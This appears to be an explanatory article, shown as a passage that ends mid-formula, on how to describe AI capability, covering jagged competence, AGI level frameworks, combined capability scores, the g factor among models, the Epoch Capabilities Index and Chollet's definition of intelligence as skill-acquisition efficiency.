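# Restricted competence and general intelligence: how to describe what AI can do now

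## What is the difference between narrow, general and human-level AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds computer systems to do things people need intelligence for, such as playing chess, translating a letter or proving a theorem. For most of the field's history, each system did one such thing. The leading systems of late 2026 do a great many, some far better than people and some worse, and researchers disagree about what to call these systems. In November 2026 AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers dating from 1859. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how the mathematician Alpöge guided the search and found the proof with Claude, a model from the company Anthropic. In the same month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six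 models that had tried the everyday work of the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, including the two models at the top of Epoch's capability index.

### Narrow, general and jagged

A narrow AI system is competent at one task or a small family of tasks. The chess engine Stockfish, for example, plays better than any human but cannot summarise a letter. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system with human-level competence across most cognitive tasks, though definitions differ on which tasks count, which humans to compare it with and how independently it must work. The two differ in generality, which is the breadth of tasks on which a system reaches a stated level of performance.

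Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models of late 2026, is not narrow in the way Stockfish is. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) asked it to turn a tiny USB keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console. He knew of no public instructions for this. The model read the code of the two programs that control the keyboard, worked out how to colour the keys and read the knob, and wrote six playable games on the first try. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, also asked it to rebuild a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. He found no major errors in the scholarship, but the first version was a joyless fifteen-week course with tests, and the next was a children's game about ringing bells. The model fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but it had noticed none of them itself.

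This pattern is usually called jaggedness, meaning large differences in a system's ability across tasks that people find similarly hard. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) describes "pockets" of high competence next to "holes" of high error, where a small change of wording can turn a correct answer into a confident wrong one. According to *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026), Gans credits the phrase "jagged intelligence" to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Dell'Acqua and colleagues used a slightly older image, the jagged frontier, in 2023 for a field experiment in which AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked much the same.

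People's abilities are uneven too, but in familiar ways. An employer who learns that an applicant can prove theorems can safely assume that she can also follow written instructions. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that such assumptions go badly wrong with AI, because current models lack some of the abilities that produce human performance, such as monitoring one's own work and correcting mistakes along the way. If so, a model's excellent result on one task is weak evidence of how well it will do on a closely related one.

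### Where the term AGI comes from

Mark Gubrud first used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on military technologies. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, and that could be used in almost any operation that would otherwise need a human mind. Shane Legg, who did not know Gubrud's article, came up with the same phrase in 2001 for a book that Ben Goertzel was planning. Goertzel and Pennachin published the book under that title in 2007. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote, recounts this history.

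The meaning of "artificial general intelligence" has changed over time. The 2007 book's definition required some self-understanding and the ability to learn to solve problems that were unknown when the system was created. Legg and Goertzel popularized a simpler definition, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. This definition is easy to remember, but it doesn't specify which people or which tasks.

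### The Levels of AGI framework

The best-known attempt to replace a single threshold for AGI with a scale is *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023). It places every system on two axes. Performance, or depth, is how well a system does a given task compared with people. Generality, or breadth, is the range of tasks on which it reaches a target level. Morris and colleagues used both axes because some writers had already called the chat models of 2023 AGI on the basis of breadth alone. They replied that a model that can attempt mathematics but does not reliably get it right has breadth without enough depth.

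| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples, as rated in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | None | Calculator software | Online crowd work done by people |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program of 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri; language models on short essays | None |
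| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly; the image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4, Exceptional ("Virtuoso" in earlier versions) | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | The chess computer Deep Blue; the Go program AlphaGo | None |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than every human | Stockfish; AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes | None (the name would be artificial superintelligence) |

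From level 2 upwards, the comparison group is adults who have the relevant skill. For English writing, that means people who are literate and fluent in English. The general column covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. In this framework, robotic ability makes a system more general but is not required for AGI.

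A general system's rating depends on the level it reaches on *most* cognitive tasks, however well it does on the rest. A model that outdoes 99% of mathematicians but sits at the 40th percentile of skilled adults on most other work is rated Emerging AGI, the lowest level that counts as AI. A system could therefore resolve the Riemann hypothesis without changing its general rating. In 2023 Morris and colleagues gave mathematics as an example of a task on which the frontier models were merely Emerging. That judgement is now badly out of date, but the rating rule still holds.

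A more serious weakness is that nobody can yet apply the rule precisely. Morris and colleagues give no list of tasks and decline to say what share counts as "most". They expect it to be very high but below 100%, since individual people also have gaps and still count as generally intelligent. They call their own placements approximate. Ruling a system out is easier because it takes only a set of tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot.

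A separate scale for autonomy, also from 0 to 5, describes how people use a system. At level 0 a person works without AI. At level 1 the AI is a tool for minor sub-tasks, and at level 2 it is a consultant that does substantial tasks when asked, such as summarising a stack of documents. At level 3 the person and the AI collaborate as equals. At level 4 the AI leads and a person gives guidance or handles parts of the job, and at level 5 the AI is a fully autonomous agent. Greater ability makes the higher levels possible, but people may still choose a lower one, as when a driving examiner needs the car's automation switched off.

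### How general is general?

The framework has six grades of performance and only two of breadth, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, think it a valuable start but insist that generality comes in degrees, since a forecast of a system's effects depends on how narrow or how general it is. They propose five levels, plus a zero for a system that can do nothing in any domain:

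- G.1: mastery of one task, with no transfer even to close neighbours. Their example is AlphaGo.
- G.2: mastery of a family of related tasks, such as board games. They place Waymo's self-driving car here, because driving and navigation form a bundle.
- G.3: success in several domains that call on different abilities, for example language, logic and creative work.
- G.4: success in the majority of human cognitive domains.
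- G.5: the entire range of human cognitive tasks.

They also distinguish breadth from autonomy, and their examples show that a system can have one without the other. A Waymo car makes its own decisions in traffic but can do little except drive. ChatGPT-3.5 could translate, give advice and write programs, but it did nothing until somebody typed. People often treat the two as one property when they imagine AGI.

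Unlike the original framework, the finer scale doesn't specify what percentile of human performance counts as "success". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put ChatGPT-3.5 and the much more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet at the same level of breadth, G.3. A system's breadth depends on the performance required. A current general-purpose model might well reach G.4 if it only has to match an unskilled adult, but it would be far less general if it had to match the 99th percentile of specialists. A claim about generality therefore has no definite meaning unless it specifies a performance level.

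### What "human-level" leaves out

Where "human-level" falls on these scales depends on how one defines the comparison. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, observes that a phrase like "better than the average human" leaves at least three choices unstated: which humans, at which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. The comparison also requires a fourth choice, whether to assess a single task or a whole job.

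Definitions of human-level AI differ in which people they use as the baseline. Morris and colleagues use adults who have the relevant skill. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Mollick's working definition of AGI uses most human experts. These baselines can set very different standards. A below-average radiologist still reads scans better than nearly every adult who has finished secondary school, so software that matched her would rank near the top of Burnell and colleagues' sample but below the middle of her profession.

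The choice of tasks can also change whether a system counts as AGI. OpenAI's charter uses "most economically valuable work", which leaves out abilities that nobody pays for. Mollick counts only intellectual tasks one can do with a computer. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus included cooking in an arbitrary kitchen among his tests for AGI. Current systems would do poorly on that test. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a figure from Stanford's 2026 AI Index that robots succeed at 12% of real household tasks.

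Comparisons between AI and people also depend on the tools and time each side has. Burnell and colleagues want the people to have the same tools as the AI. Morris and colleagues leave the matter open, but point out that it may make sense to compare a self-driving car with a driver who has modern safety aids, since that is who would otherwise be on the road. Time is the easiest condition to overlook. RE-Bench is a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) made up of AI research problems. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites results from the 2025 AI Index in which the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With 32 hours, the humans scored twice as high as the agents.

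With two hours, the agents scored about four times as high as the experts, but with 32 hours, the experts scored about twice as high as the agents. If the extra time didn't lower the agents' scores, then the experts scored at least about eight times as high with sixteen times as many hours. The agents gained much less from the extra time. The same benchmark could therefore have been reported as a decisive win for either side, depending on the time limit. These agents are long out of date, and their scores are no guide to how current models would perform.

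The last choice is between a task and a job. A job contains many tasks and requires noticing which one comes next. Mollick points out that in most jobs, using a computer is only one task among many. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports a test made up of simulated nine-hour workdays, with duties that change during the day and company rules to follow. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days, Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, and 13 of the 18 models fewer than 20%.

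A system can score high on single tasks and still score low on whole days. For example, a system that gets each of 36 independent steps right 99% of the time will get all 36 right about 70% of the time. (These numbers are illustrative; ORGWorld's days need not have 36 steps, and real errors are seldom independent.) Human workers also make mistakes at each step, probably more of them, but if *Cognitive Dark Matter* is right about metacognition, they recover by noticing that something has gone wrong and going back.

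Whether Claude Fable 5.2 counts as human-level depends on the task and on the people it is compared with. At programming keyboard games, it is well above the level of adults with a secondary education, most of whom cannot program at all. That gap would shrink, perhaps a good deal, if those adults had a year with a patient teacher. At Epoch AI's research work, the model is below the level of Epoch's own staff. Its 69.6% score on simulated workdays doesn't show whether it is at human level unless we also know how many of those days an ordinary employee would complete.

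### Performance in a test and underlying capability

All these comparisons are based on performance, which is what a system did on a particular occasion with a particular test setup (the software, tools, instructions and budget it had). Researchers have to infer capability, which is what the system is able to do, from its performance.

Benchmark scores can overstate an AI system's ability. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, note that benchmarks often contain only tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train a model specifically to do well on a test. Burnell and colleagues add that the answers may already be in the training data, in which case a high score shows familiarity with the questions more than the ability they are meant to measure. They therefore recommend private test questions.

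A test can also understate what a system can do. A poor prompt or a missing tool can make a model fail at a task it could otherwise have done, so a failure shows only that the system did not do the task under that setup. A clean success is stronger evidence, but it doesn't show how often the system would succeed. Burnell and colleagues warn that repeated runs of one complex task can give wildly different results. Someone worried about misuse would count a model that succeeds in three runs out of ten as able to do the task, but an employer would not. Marcus makes reliability part of his definition of AGI, which *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) reproduces: "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence".

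There is also some doubt about whether a capability belongs to the model alone or to the whole system. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people will use and because developers often do not disclose how the parts fit together. They acknowledge that the same model then seems more intelligent with better software around it, even though a person does not become more intelligent by picking up a calculator. If the system can go online, a test of its memory for historical facts becomes a test of web searching.

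Morris and colleagues rate AI systems by their potential. A system that has shown it can do the tasks gets the corresponding level, even if law, ethics or public resistance keeps it out of use. They acknowledge that its level in practice may be lower. Their table lists DALL-E 2 as Expert because it draws better than most people can. With ordinary users it may have performed only at the Competent level, because most of them could not write the prompts that brought out its best work, and skilled prompt writers began selling prompts to other people.

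## Can generality be measured as a single score?

A person who takes an intelligence test gets a single score, and several research groups have tried to give AI systems one too. To do so, they have to choose which abilities to test, how to combine the results and what a step on the scale means. These choices can greatly affect the score. GPT-5 scores 57% on one scale and about 24% on another, although both scores come from essentially the same test results.

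### A test battery from psychology

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It tests for AGI with the kinds of task psychologists give to people. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which sums up about a century of statistical work on which mental abilities correlate. Nearly all major clinical intelligence tests now follow the theory, openly or implicitly.

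The theory arranges abilities in three layers. General intelligence is at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and short-term memory are in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities, such as working out the rule behind a series of shapes, are at the bottom. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) sets out the psychologist Kevin McGrew's version, which has sixteen broad abilities, including smell, touch and bodily coordination. The AI battery, which McGrew helped to write, leaves out the physical abilities and rearranges the rest into ten domains, each worth ten points out of a hundred.

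| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Name the Big Five personality traits | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a competition algebra problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several constraints | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Answer questions about a film just watched | 2 | 4 |
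| Long-term memory storage | Recall the address someone gave earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Say which flat shape folds into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk; repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | React to a signal; copy text quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

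Most items have a pass mark. For the two commonsense points, a model without web search must get more than 85% on a set of questions about everyday physics and more than 80% on a set about everyday morality, with no partial credit. In science, the top grade on an American Advanced Placement exam in physics, chemistry or biology earns one point, up to a maximum of two. Testers should also check that the model has not memorised the answers and can cope with rephrased questions. Hendrycks and colleagues treat existing datasets mainly as a guide. People grade much of the battery by hand, so two careful graders could reach different totals.

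A model gets no extra points for ability beyond the pass mark. The hardest algebra and geometry items are school-competition problems, and GPT-5 already has all ten points for mathematics. A later model that could help prove the Riemann hypothesis would get the same ten. Hendrycks and colleagues designed the score this way because they want to measure the range of one educated person, not the combined skills of all educated people.

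GPT-5 gained most in mathematics, reasoning and hearing, but both models scored zero in long-term memory storage. Chat models of that period learned nothing from one conversation to the next. Developers got around this by feeding them long documents at the start of a session, and used web search to make up for their unreliable recall of facts. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that long inputs take a lot of computation and fail when a task builds up weeks of context, and that people who mistake a workaround for the missing ability will misjudge how close AGI is.

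Neither column describes the models of late 2026. In August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November, takes its scores from the same table. The totals are more useful as a demonstration of the method than as a description of current AI.

Aguilera Briones sees an advantage in the borrowed theory, since the people who propose the definition cannot change the list of abilities to get the verdict they want. They still choose the weights, the conditions for the memory tests and the rule for combining the scores. GPT-5's score would rise from 57% to 68% if knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics together counted for half the total and the other seven domains shared the rest. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, and they acknowledge that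 other weights could be reasonable.

### When an average hides a missing ability

Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that their total score can be misleading. A system could score 90% overall but zero for memory storage, a kind of amnesia that would severely limit what it could do. They compare a mind to an engine, whose power depends on its weakest parts, and recommend publishing the full profile of scores along with the total.

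If the weakest part limits the whole, it seems odd to take an average, because an average lets a strength in one domain make up for a failure in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, therefore replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages called the generalized mean. For domain scores s₁ to sₙ, it is

M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n]^(1/p)

The number p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. At p = 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores. At p = −1, it gives the harmonic mean, and as p approaches negative infinity, it approaches the lowest score.

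Suppose a system scores 100 in five domains and 10 in the other five. Its arithmetic mean is 55. Its geometric mean is the square root of 100 × 10, or 31.6, and its harmonic mean is 2 / (1/100 + 1/10), or 18.2. A system that scored 55 in every domain would get 55 by all three methods. The gap between the arithmetic mean and the other two therefore measures unevenness.

Fourati's coherence score is the average height of M(p) as p runs from −1 to 1. GPT-4 gets 7% and GPT-5 gets 24%. (Fourati starts from an ordinary average of 58% for GPT-5, a point above the published total.)

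The coherence score of 24% depends heavily on how Fourati handles zeros. One of GPT-5's ten scores is zero, which would make the geometric mean zero regardless of the other nine. Fourati therefore replaces every zero with a floor of 0.0001%, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. A floor of 1% would raise the geometric mean to about 39% and the coherence score to about 36%. No memory test could be precise enough to distinguish a true ability of 0.0001% from one of 1%, so we can't use the data to choose between these floors.

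The same sensitivity makes small gains look large. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% on memory storage and is otherwise unchanged. Its ordinary average would rise by three points, but its geometric mean would rise from 16% to roughly 55%. That may be fair if memory was holding everything else back. But this is a strong assumption, and Fourati tests it only by noting that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's scores on a hard reasoning benchmark, which were 10% and 18% depending on the version. A benchmark's designers choose its difficulty, so a similar percentage is weak support.

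The result also depends on how finely one divides the abilities. GPT-5 scored about 60% in auditory processing because it transcribes speech well, but it scored zero on rhythm, musical judgement and telling speech sounds apart. The geometric mean of these sub-skill scores is close to zero. Fourati concludes that even 24% is too high. One could equally conclude that the method is too harsh, since almost any mind would score zero on some ability if the list were long enough. A person blind from birth would score zero for visual processing, but nobody would infer that she lacked general intelligence.

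### The g factor in people and in AI

Psychologists give people a single score because results on different mental tests are correlated, not because they have found the right way to add up abilities. In 1904 Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even very different ones. He proposed that a single general factor, *g*, explained this pattern.

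Factor analysis is the standard way to look for such a factor. Researchers give the same set of tests to many people and calculate how strongly each pair of tests correlates. They then look for the one weighted sum of the scores that captures as much as possible of the differences between people. After removing it, they can repeat the search on whatever variation is left. (Strictly speaking, this recipe is principal component analysis. Factor analysis proper also separates out the part of each score that is peculiar to one test.)

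When every pair of K tests has the same correlation r, the first component accounts for (1 + (K − 1)r) / K of the variation. For five tests, that share is 52% if r is 0.4 and 20% if the tests are unrelated, which is no more than any one test contributes by itself. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gives 40–60% as the usual figure for human test batteries.

The statistical pattern is well established. The g factors found with different test batteries correlate above 0.95 with one another, and g predicts job performance and success in education. Psychologists disagree about what causes the pattern. Spearman proposed a kind of mental energy. Godfrey Thomson replied in 1916 that the same pattern would appear if each test drew on many small processes and different tests shared some of them. On Thomson's view, g is a useful summary but does not measure any single thing in the head.

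Krakauer applied the method to AI by treating models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. The data cover 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025 and 14 benchmarks, though only 42% of the possible scores were available. Eight benchmarks had enough overlap to compare every pair, and all 28 correlations were positive, averaging 0.82. Nineteen models had complete scores on five core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first component accounted for 90% of the variation in these scores, far more than it does in people.

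Some of that 90% arises because later models are better than earlier ones at nearly everything, which makes scores on all the benchmarks rise together. When Krakauer subtracted the trend over time, the figure fell to 77%. Developers also train their models on overlapping text and aim at the same well-known benchmarks, so the remaining correlation need not come from a shared underlying ability.

The "fall" in Krakauer's title comes from grouping the models into three periods and analysing their scores on four benchmarks. The first component accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven models from the following six months, and 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer suggests that general ability has begun to break up into specialities, now that some models work through problems step by step before they answer. This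 is plausible, but four models are far too few to show it. With purely random scores for four models on four benchmarks, the first component would typically account for roughly 60% of the variation. Krakauer also says the sample is too small to confirm a second factor, and found that the first component stayed above 90% when models were added one after another instead of being analysed in separate groups.

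Krakauer's other evidence for specialisation is that most correlations between the five benchmarks are negative once the general component is removed, with an average of −0.24. This is weak evidence that skill on one benchmark comes at the expense of another, because arithmetic alone would produce nearly the same average. The five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the general component, so each model's remaining scores must add up to about zero, and five quantities of similar size that sum to zero have an average correlation of about −0.25. The two correlations that stayed clearly positive, between competition mathematics and graduate science and between school arithmetic and programming, are more informative. They fit a modest split between hard reasoning and routine execution.

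A strong g among models would show that they rank in roughly the same order from one benchmark to the next, but not that they are near human level. A group of models that all scored very poorly on every benchmark could have a nearly perfect g if their ranking stayed the same. The ordinary average in the Hendrycks battery measures the level of performance but doesn't measure whether abilities are correlated. People who call a model "generally intelligent" often switch between these two meanings.

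### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

If one dimension accounts for most of the differences between language models, a single number should rank them well. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, gives each model such a number by combining many benchmarks into one scale. This lets Epoch keep comparing models after individual benchmarks reach saturation, the point at which scores are too high to separate systems.

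The index rests on a formula that Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, sets out. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 1, a model should score 73% when its capability is one unit above the difficulty, 88% when it is two units above, and 27% when it is one unit below. If the slope is steep, a small gain in capability takes a model from a low score to a high one.

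Epoch estimates all these values together, by finding the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known scores. An old model and a new one with no benchmark in common can then be compared through a third model that shares benchmarks with each of them. A model needs at least four benchmark results to get a score. Epoch set the scale arbitrarily, by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, and there is no maximum.

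The index distinguishes clearly between generations of models but poorly between competing models. In Epoch AI's table for the summer of 2026, Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5, GPT-5.5 Pro 161.7, Claude Opus 5 161.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol 161.1. The 90% interval for Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8 and includes the other three scores, so the table gives no good reason to prefer any one of the four.

Sub-scores for mathematics and software can reveal differences that the overall index hides. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the overall index and re-estimates a model's capability using only the benchmarks in one field. A model with an overall score of 155 and a mathematics score of 160 does as well at mathematics as expected of a model with an overall score of 160. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026)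 reports that Anthropic's models usually score higher in software, and lower in mathematics, than they do overall, though for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 the gap in mathematics is less than a point. A programmer and a mathematician could therefore have good reasons to choose different models with the same overall score.

These sub-scores compare models with each other, not with people. Epoch scales each field to the same level as the general index, so if every model were very bad at some kind of work, a typical model's sub-score for that work would still look normal. The index is therefore useful for comparing models but poor at revealing weaknesses they all share. It also omits abilities that no benchmark measures, and it can overrate a model trained to do well on existing benchmarks. Developers may also publish only their best results, but Epoch reduces the effect of this by running its own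 tests and using independent leaderboards.

### DeepMind's profile of ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose comparing AI with people directly, without adding up the results. They divide cognition into eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. They also include two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition, which draw on several of the others.

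This list overlaps with the Hendrycks battery, but it adds metacognition, which includes monitoring one's own thinking, as a separate faculty. Speed is one of Hendrycks's ten domains, but Burnell and colleagues measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware and networks. They also judge a system only by what it accomplishes, not by how. A model that wrote notes to itself and reread them might pass their memory tests, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues might dismiss the notes as a contortion.

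The protocol has three stages. Testers first give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. Each task should isolate one ability as far as possible, and the tasks should stay private and vary in format and difficulty. An independent party should check the tasks and the results. Testers then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a large sample of adults. Finally, for each faculty, they calculate what percentage of those adults the system outperforms. The ten percentages make up the system's cognitive profile.

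This deals with a weakness in the Hendrycks battery, where experts mostly chose the pass marks instead of measuring them on a sample of educated adults. It also makes gaps easy to see, because strength in one faculty cannot hide weakness in another. Burnell and colleagues think a system below the human median on even one faculty is likely to struggle with some real-world tasks, and one above the median on all ten is likely to do well in many real-world settings.

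Being above the median on all ten faculties is a much higher standard than being a typical person. If the faculties were unrelated, only one adult in 1,024 would meet it. They are related, as Spearman found, but even with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair (and scores that follow the bell curve), only one adult in eleven would be above the median on all ten. A system could therefore fall short of this standard and still be as well-rounded as most people. Testers who have collected the human sample can solve this by also reporting how uneven people's profiles are.

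The framework is still mostly a plan. The profiles that Burnell and colleagues published in March 2026 describe hypothetical systems, and they found large gaps in existing benchmarks for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They acknowledge that nobody has yet shown how much a weakness in each faculty matters for real work.

### Is anything general?

Some researchers think that all these tests try to measure something that doesn't exist. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that even people are not general. In its account, evolution made us good at the tasks our survival depended on, and we don't notice the others because we can't do them. Its example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player in history, who is extraordinary compared with other people but weak compared with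 an ordinary chess program.

They support this with Wolpert and Macready's 1997 No Free Lunch theorem, according to which no learning or search method does better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. Suppose, for example, that a program sees the first two digits of a three-digit string of 0s and 1s and must guess the third. There are eight possible strings. Whatever rule the program follows, it will be right about four and wrong about four, because for every string that ends in 0 there is another that starts the same way and ends in 1. A rule can beat chance only if some strings turn up more often than others and the rule tends to be right about the more common ones.

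*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) makes a related argument about the choice of tasks. It formally defines AGI relative to a set of tasks, the probability of each task, a measure of performance and a budget of resources. Suppose a system qualifies by succeeding on at least 95% of tasks. If it fails at any task, moving slightly more than 5% of the probability onto that task disqualifies it. Majumdar describes such changes as arbitrarily small, but the proof needs a shift larger than the failure rate that the definition allows. The stricter the definition, the smaller the shift needed to disqualify a system.

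Goldfeder and colleagues report that Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Elon Musk reject the claim that people are not general. Hassabis and Musk say that those who make this claim confuse general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that real people can handle only a tiny fraction of the mathematically possible problems.

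That answer is correct, but it doesn't contradict any of the definitions in use. The No Free Lunch theorem rules out being good at every conceivable problem, which neither Morris and colleagues' levels nor the Hendrycks battery requires. Nearly all mathematically possible problems are patternless, like guessing the third digit when every string is equally likely, and nobody needs a person or a machine to solve them. The tasks people have cared about are a very small and highly patterned selection, so the theorem is compatible with a system that outperforms every human at all of them.

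Majumdar's argument implies that anyone who claims a system is general must state the tasks, how much each one counts, the resources allowed and the level of performance. "GPT-5 is general" has no definite truth value until it is replaced by a claim such as "GPT-5 passes these tasks at this level without web search". People can still disagree about whether these requirements are sensible, but they can test whether a system meets them.

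Goldfeder and colleagues would drop the word "general" and measure how quickly a system learns new tasks, which is close to François Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Their goal is a system that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that people do. But somebody must decide which tasks are important, so their proposal, like AGI, requires a list of tasks.

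### Do capability scales have equal units?

Even with an agreed list of tasks, equal differences in score may not represent equal differences in capability. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same increase in temperature as a rise from 20 to 30, but Lewis argues that no scale of AI capability has this property. A higher score usually indicates a better model, but it doesn't show *how much* better. If one pupil gets six questions out of ten right and another gets four, the first is probably better at mathematics, but it would make no sense to call her 50% better.

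Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so in theory a gain from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis replies that the equal steps come from the formula, not the data. The S-shaped curve makes a rise from 27% to 50% on a benchmark count exactly as much as a rise from 50% to 73%. Other curves would fit the scores about as well but space the models differently. The choice of curve barely changes the overall picture, because the index correlates at about 0.97 with a plain ranking of the models. Lewis considers the benchmarks a more serious problem, because people design them to separate whatever models exist at the time.

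This matters for claims about how fast AI is improving. On Epoch AI's figures, the best models gained 14 points a year after reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without that kind of training. But many new benchmarks appeared around the same time, and they tested the new models' strengths: mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Lewis finds that benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones. Some of the apparent acceleration may therefore come from a change in the tests. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, and Epoch found the same acceleration in two of the three other measures it checked, though one of those two was a set of mostly recent mathematics benchmarks.

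Two respected scales can give very different measures of the same improvement. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 150.0 on the ECI and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 155.0, an ordinary gain between versions. Their 50% time horizons, meaning the length of task in human working time that a model completes half the time, were 293 and 719 minutes. If minutes were equal units of capability, the step from Opus 4.5 to 4.6 would be larger than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. Lewis takes this as a reason not to read time horizons as a direct measure of capability. The comparison doesn't show that the ECI has the right units, since a different formula could make steady progress look explosive there too.

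Scales with meaningful units exist where the ability and the result are the same thing. An extra 100 points on chess's Elo scale multiplies a player's odds of winning by about 1.8 against any opponent, and being good at chess mostly means winning at chess. Most work isn't a contest of this kind, so a model that beats another in 99.9% of coding contests, with odds of about a thousand to one, isn't necessarily a thousand times better at writing software.

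For the same reason, a score of 57% on the Hendrycks battery does not mean that GPT-5 is 57% of the way to AGI. The ten points it lacks for memory storage might be harder to gain than the other 33 put together, or much easier, and the total doesn't show which. The profile is more informative here because it shows that GPT-5 failed every test of memory storage, without requiring the reader to decide how many points that failure is worth.

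## Can AI solve problems unlike those it was trained on?

A model can do well on a test because it has practised on thousands of similar questions or because it can work out how to solve unfamiliar problems, and the score alone does not show which. The difference matters for generality because ordinary work keeps producing problems that are missing from the training data. The best evidence comes from puzzles that researchers designed to make practice useless and from mathematical problems that nobody had solved before.

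### Skill and the ability to learn

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that AI researchers were wrong to measure progress towards intelligence by comparing programs with people at particular tasks, such as board games. Developers can give a program skill at almost any task, either by writing their own knowledge of it into the program or by training the program on an enormous number of examples. A person who plays chess well must have learned it, so her skill is good evidence that she could learn other things, whereas a chess program's skill is mostly evidence about its programmers.

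Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills across some range of tasks. If two systems start with the same prior knowledge and get the same amount of practice, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. Prior knowledge and practice both count against a system, because they make skills easier to acquire. The difficulty of generalization, meaning how far the test departs from what the system practised, counts in its favour.

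To make that difficulty precise, Chollet borrows from the mathematical theory of information. Let T be the shortest program that performs perfectly on the practice examples, and S the shortest program that performs well enough in the test. The difficulty is

GD = H(S | T) / H(S)

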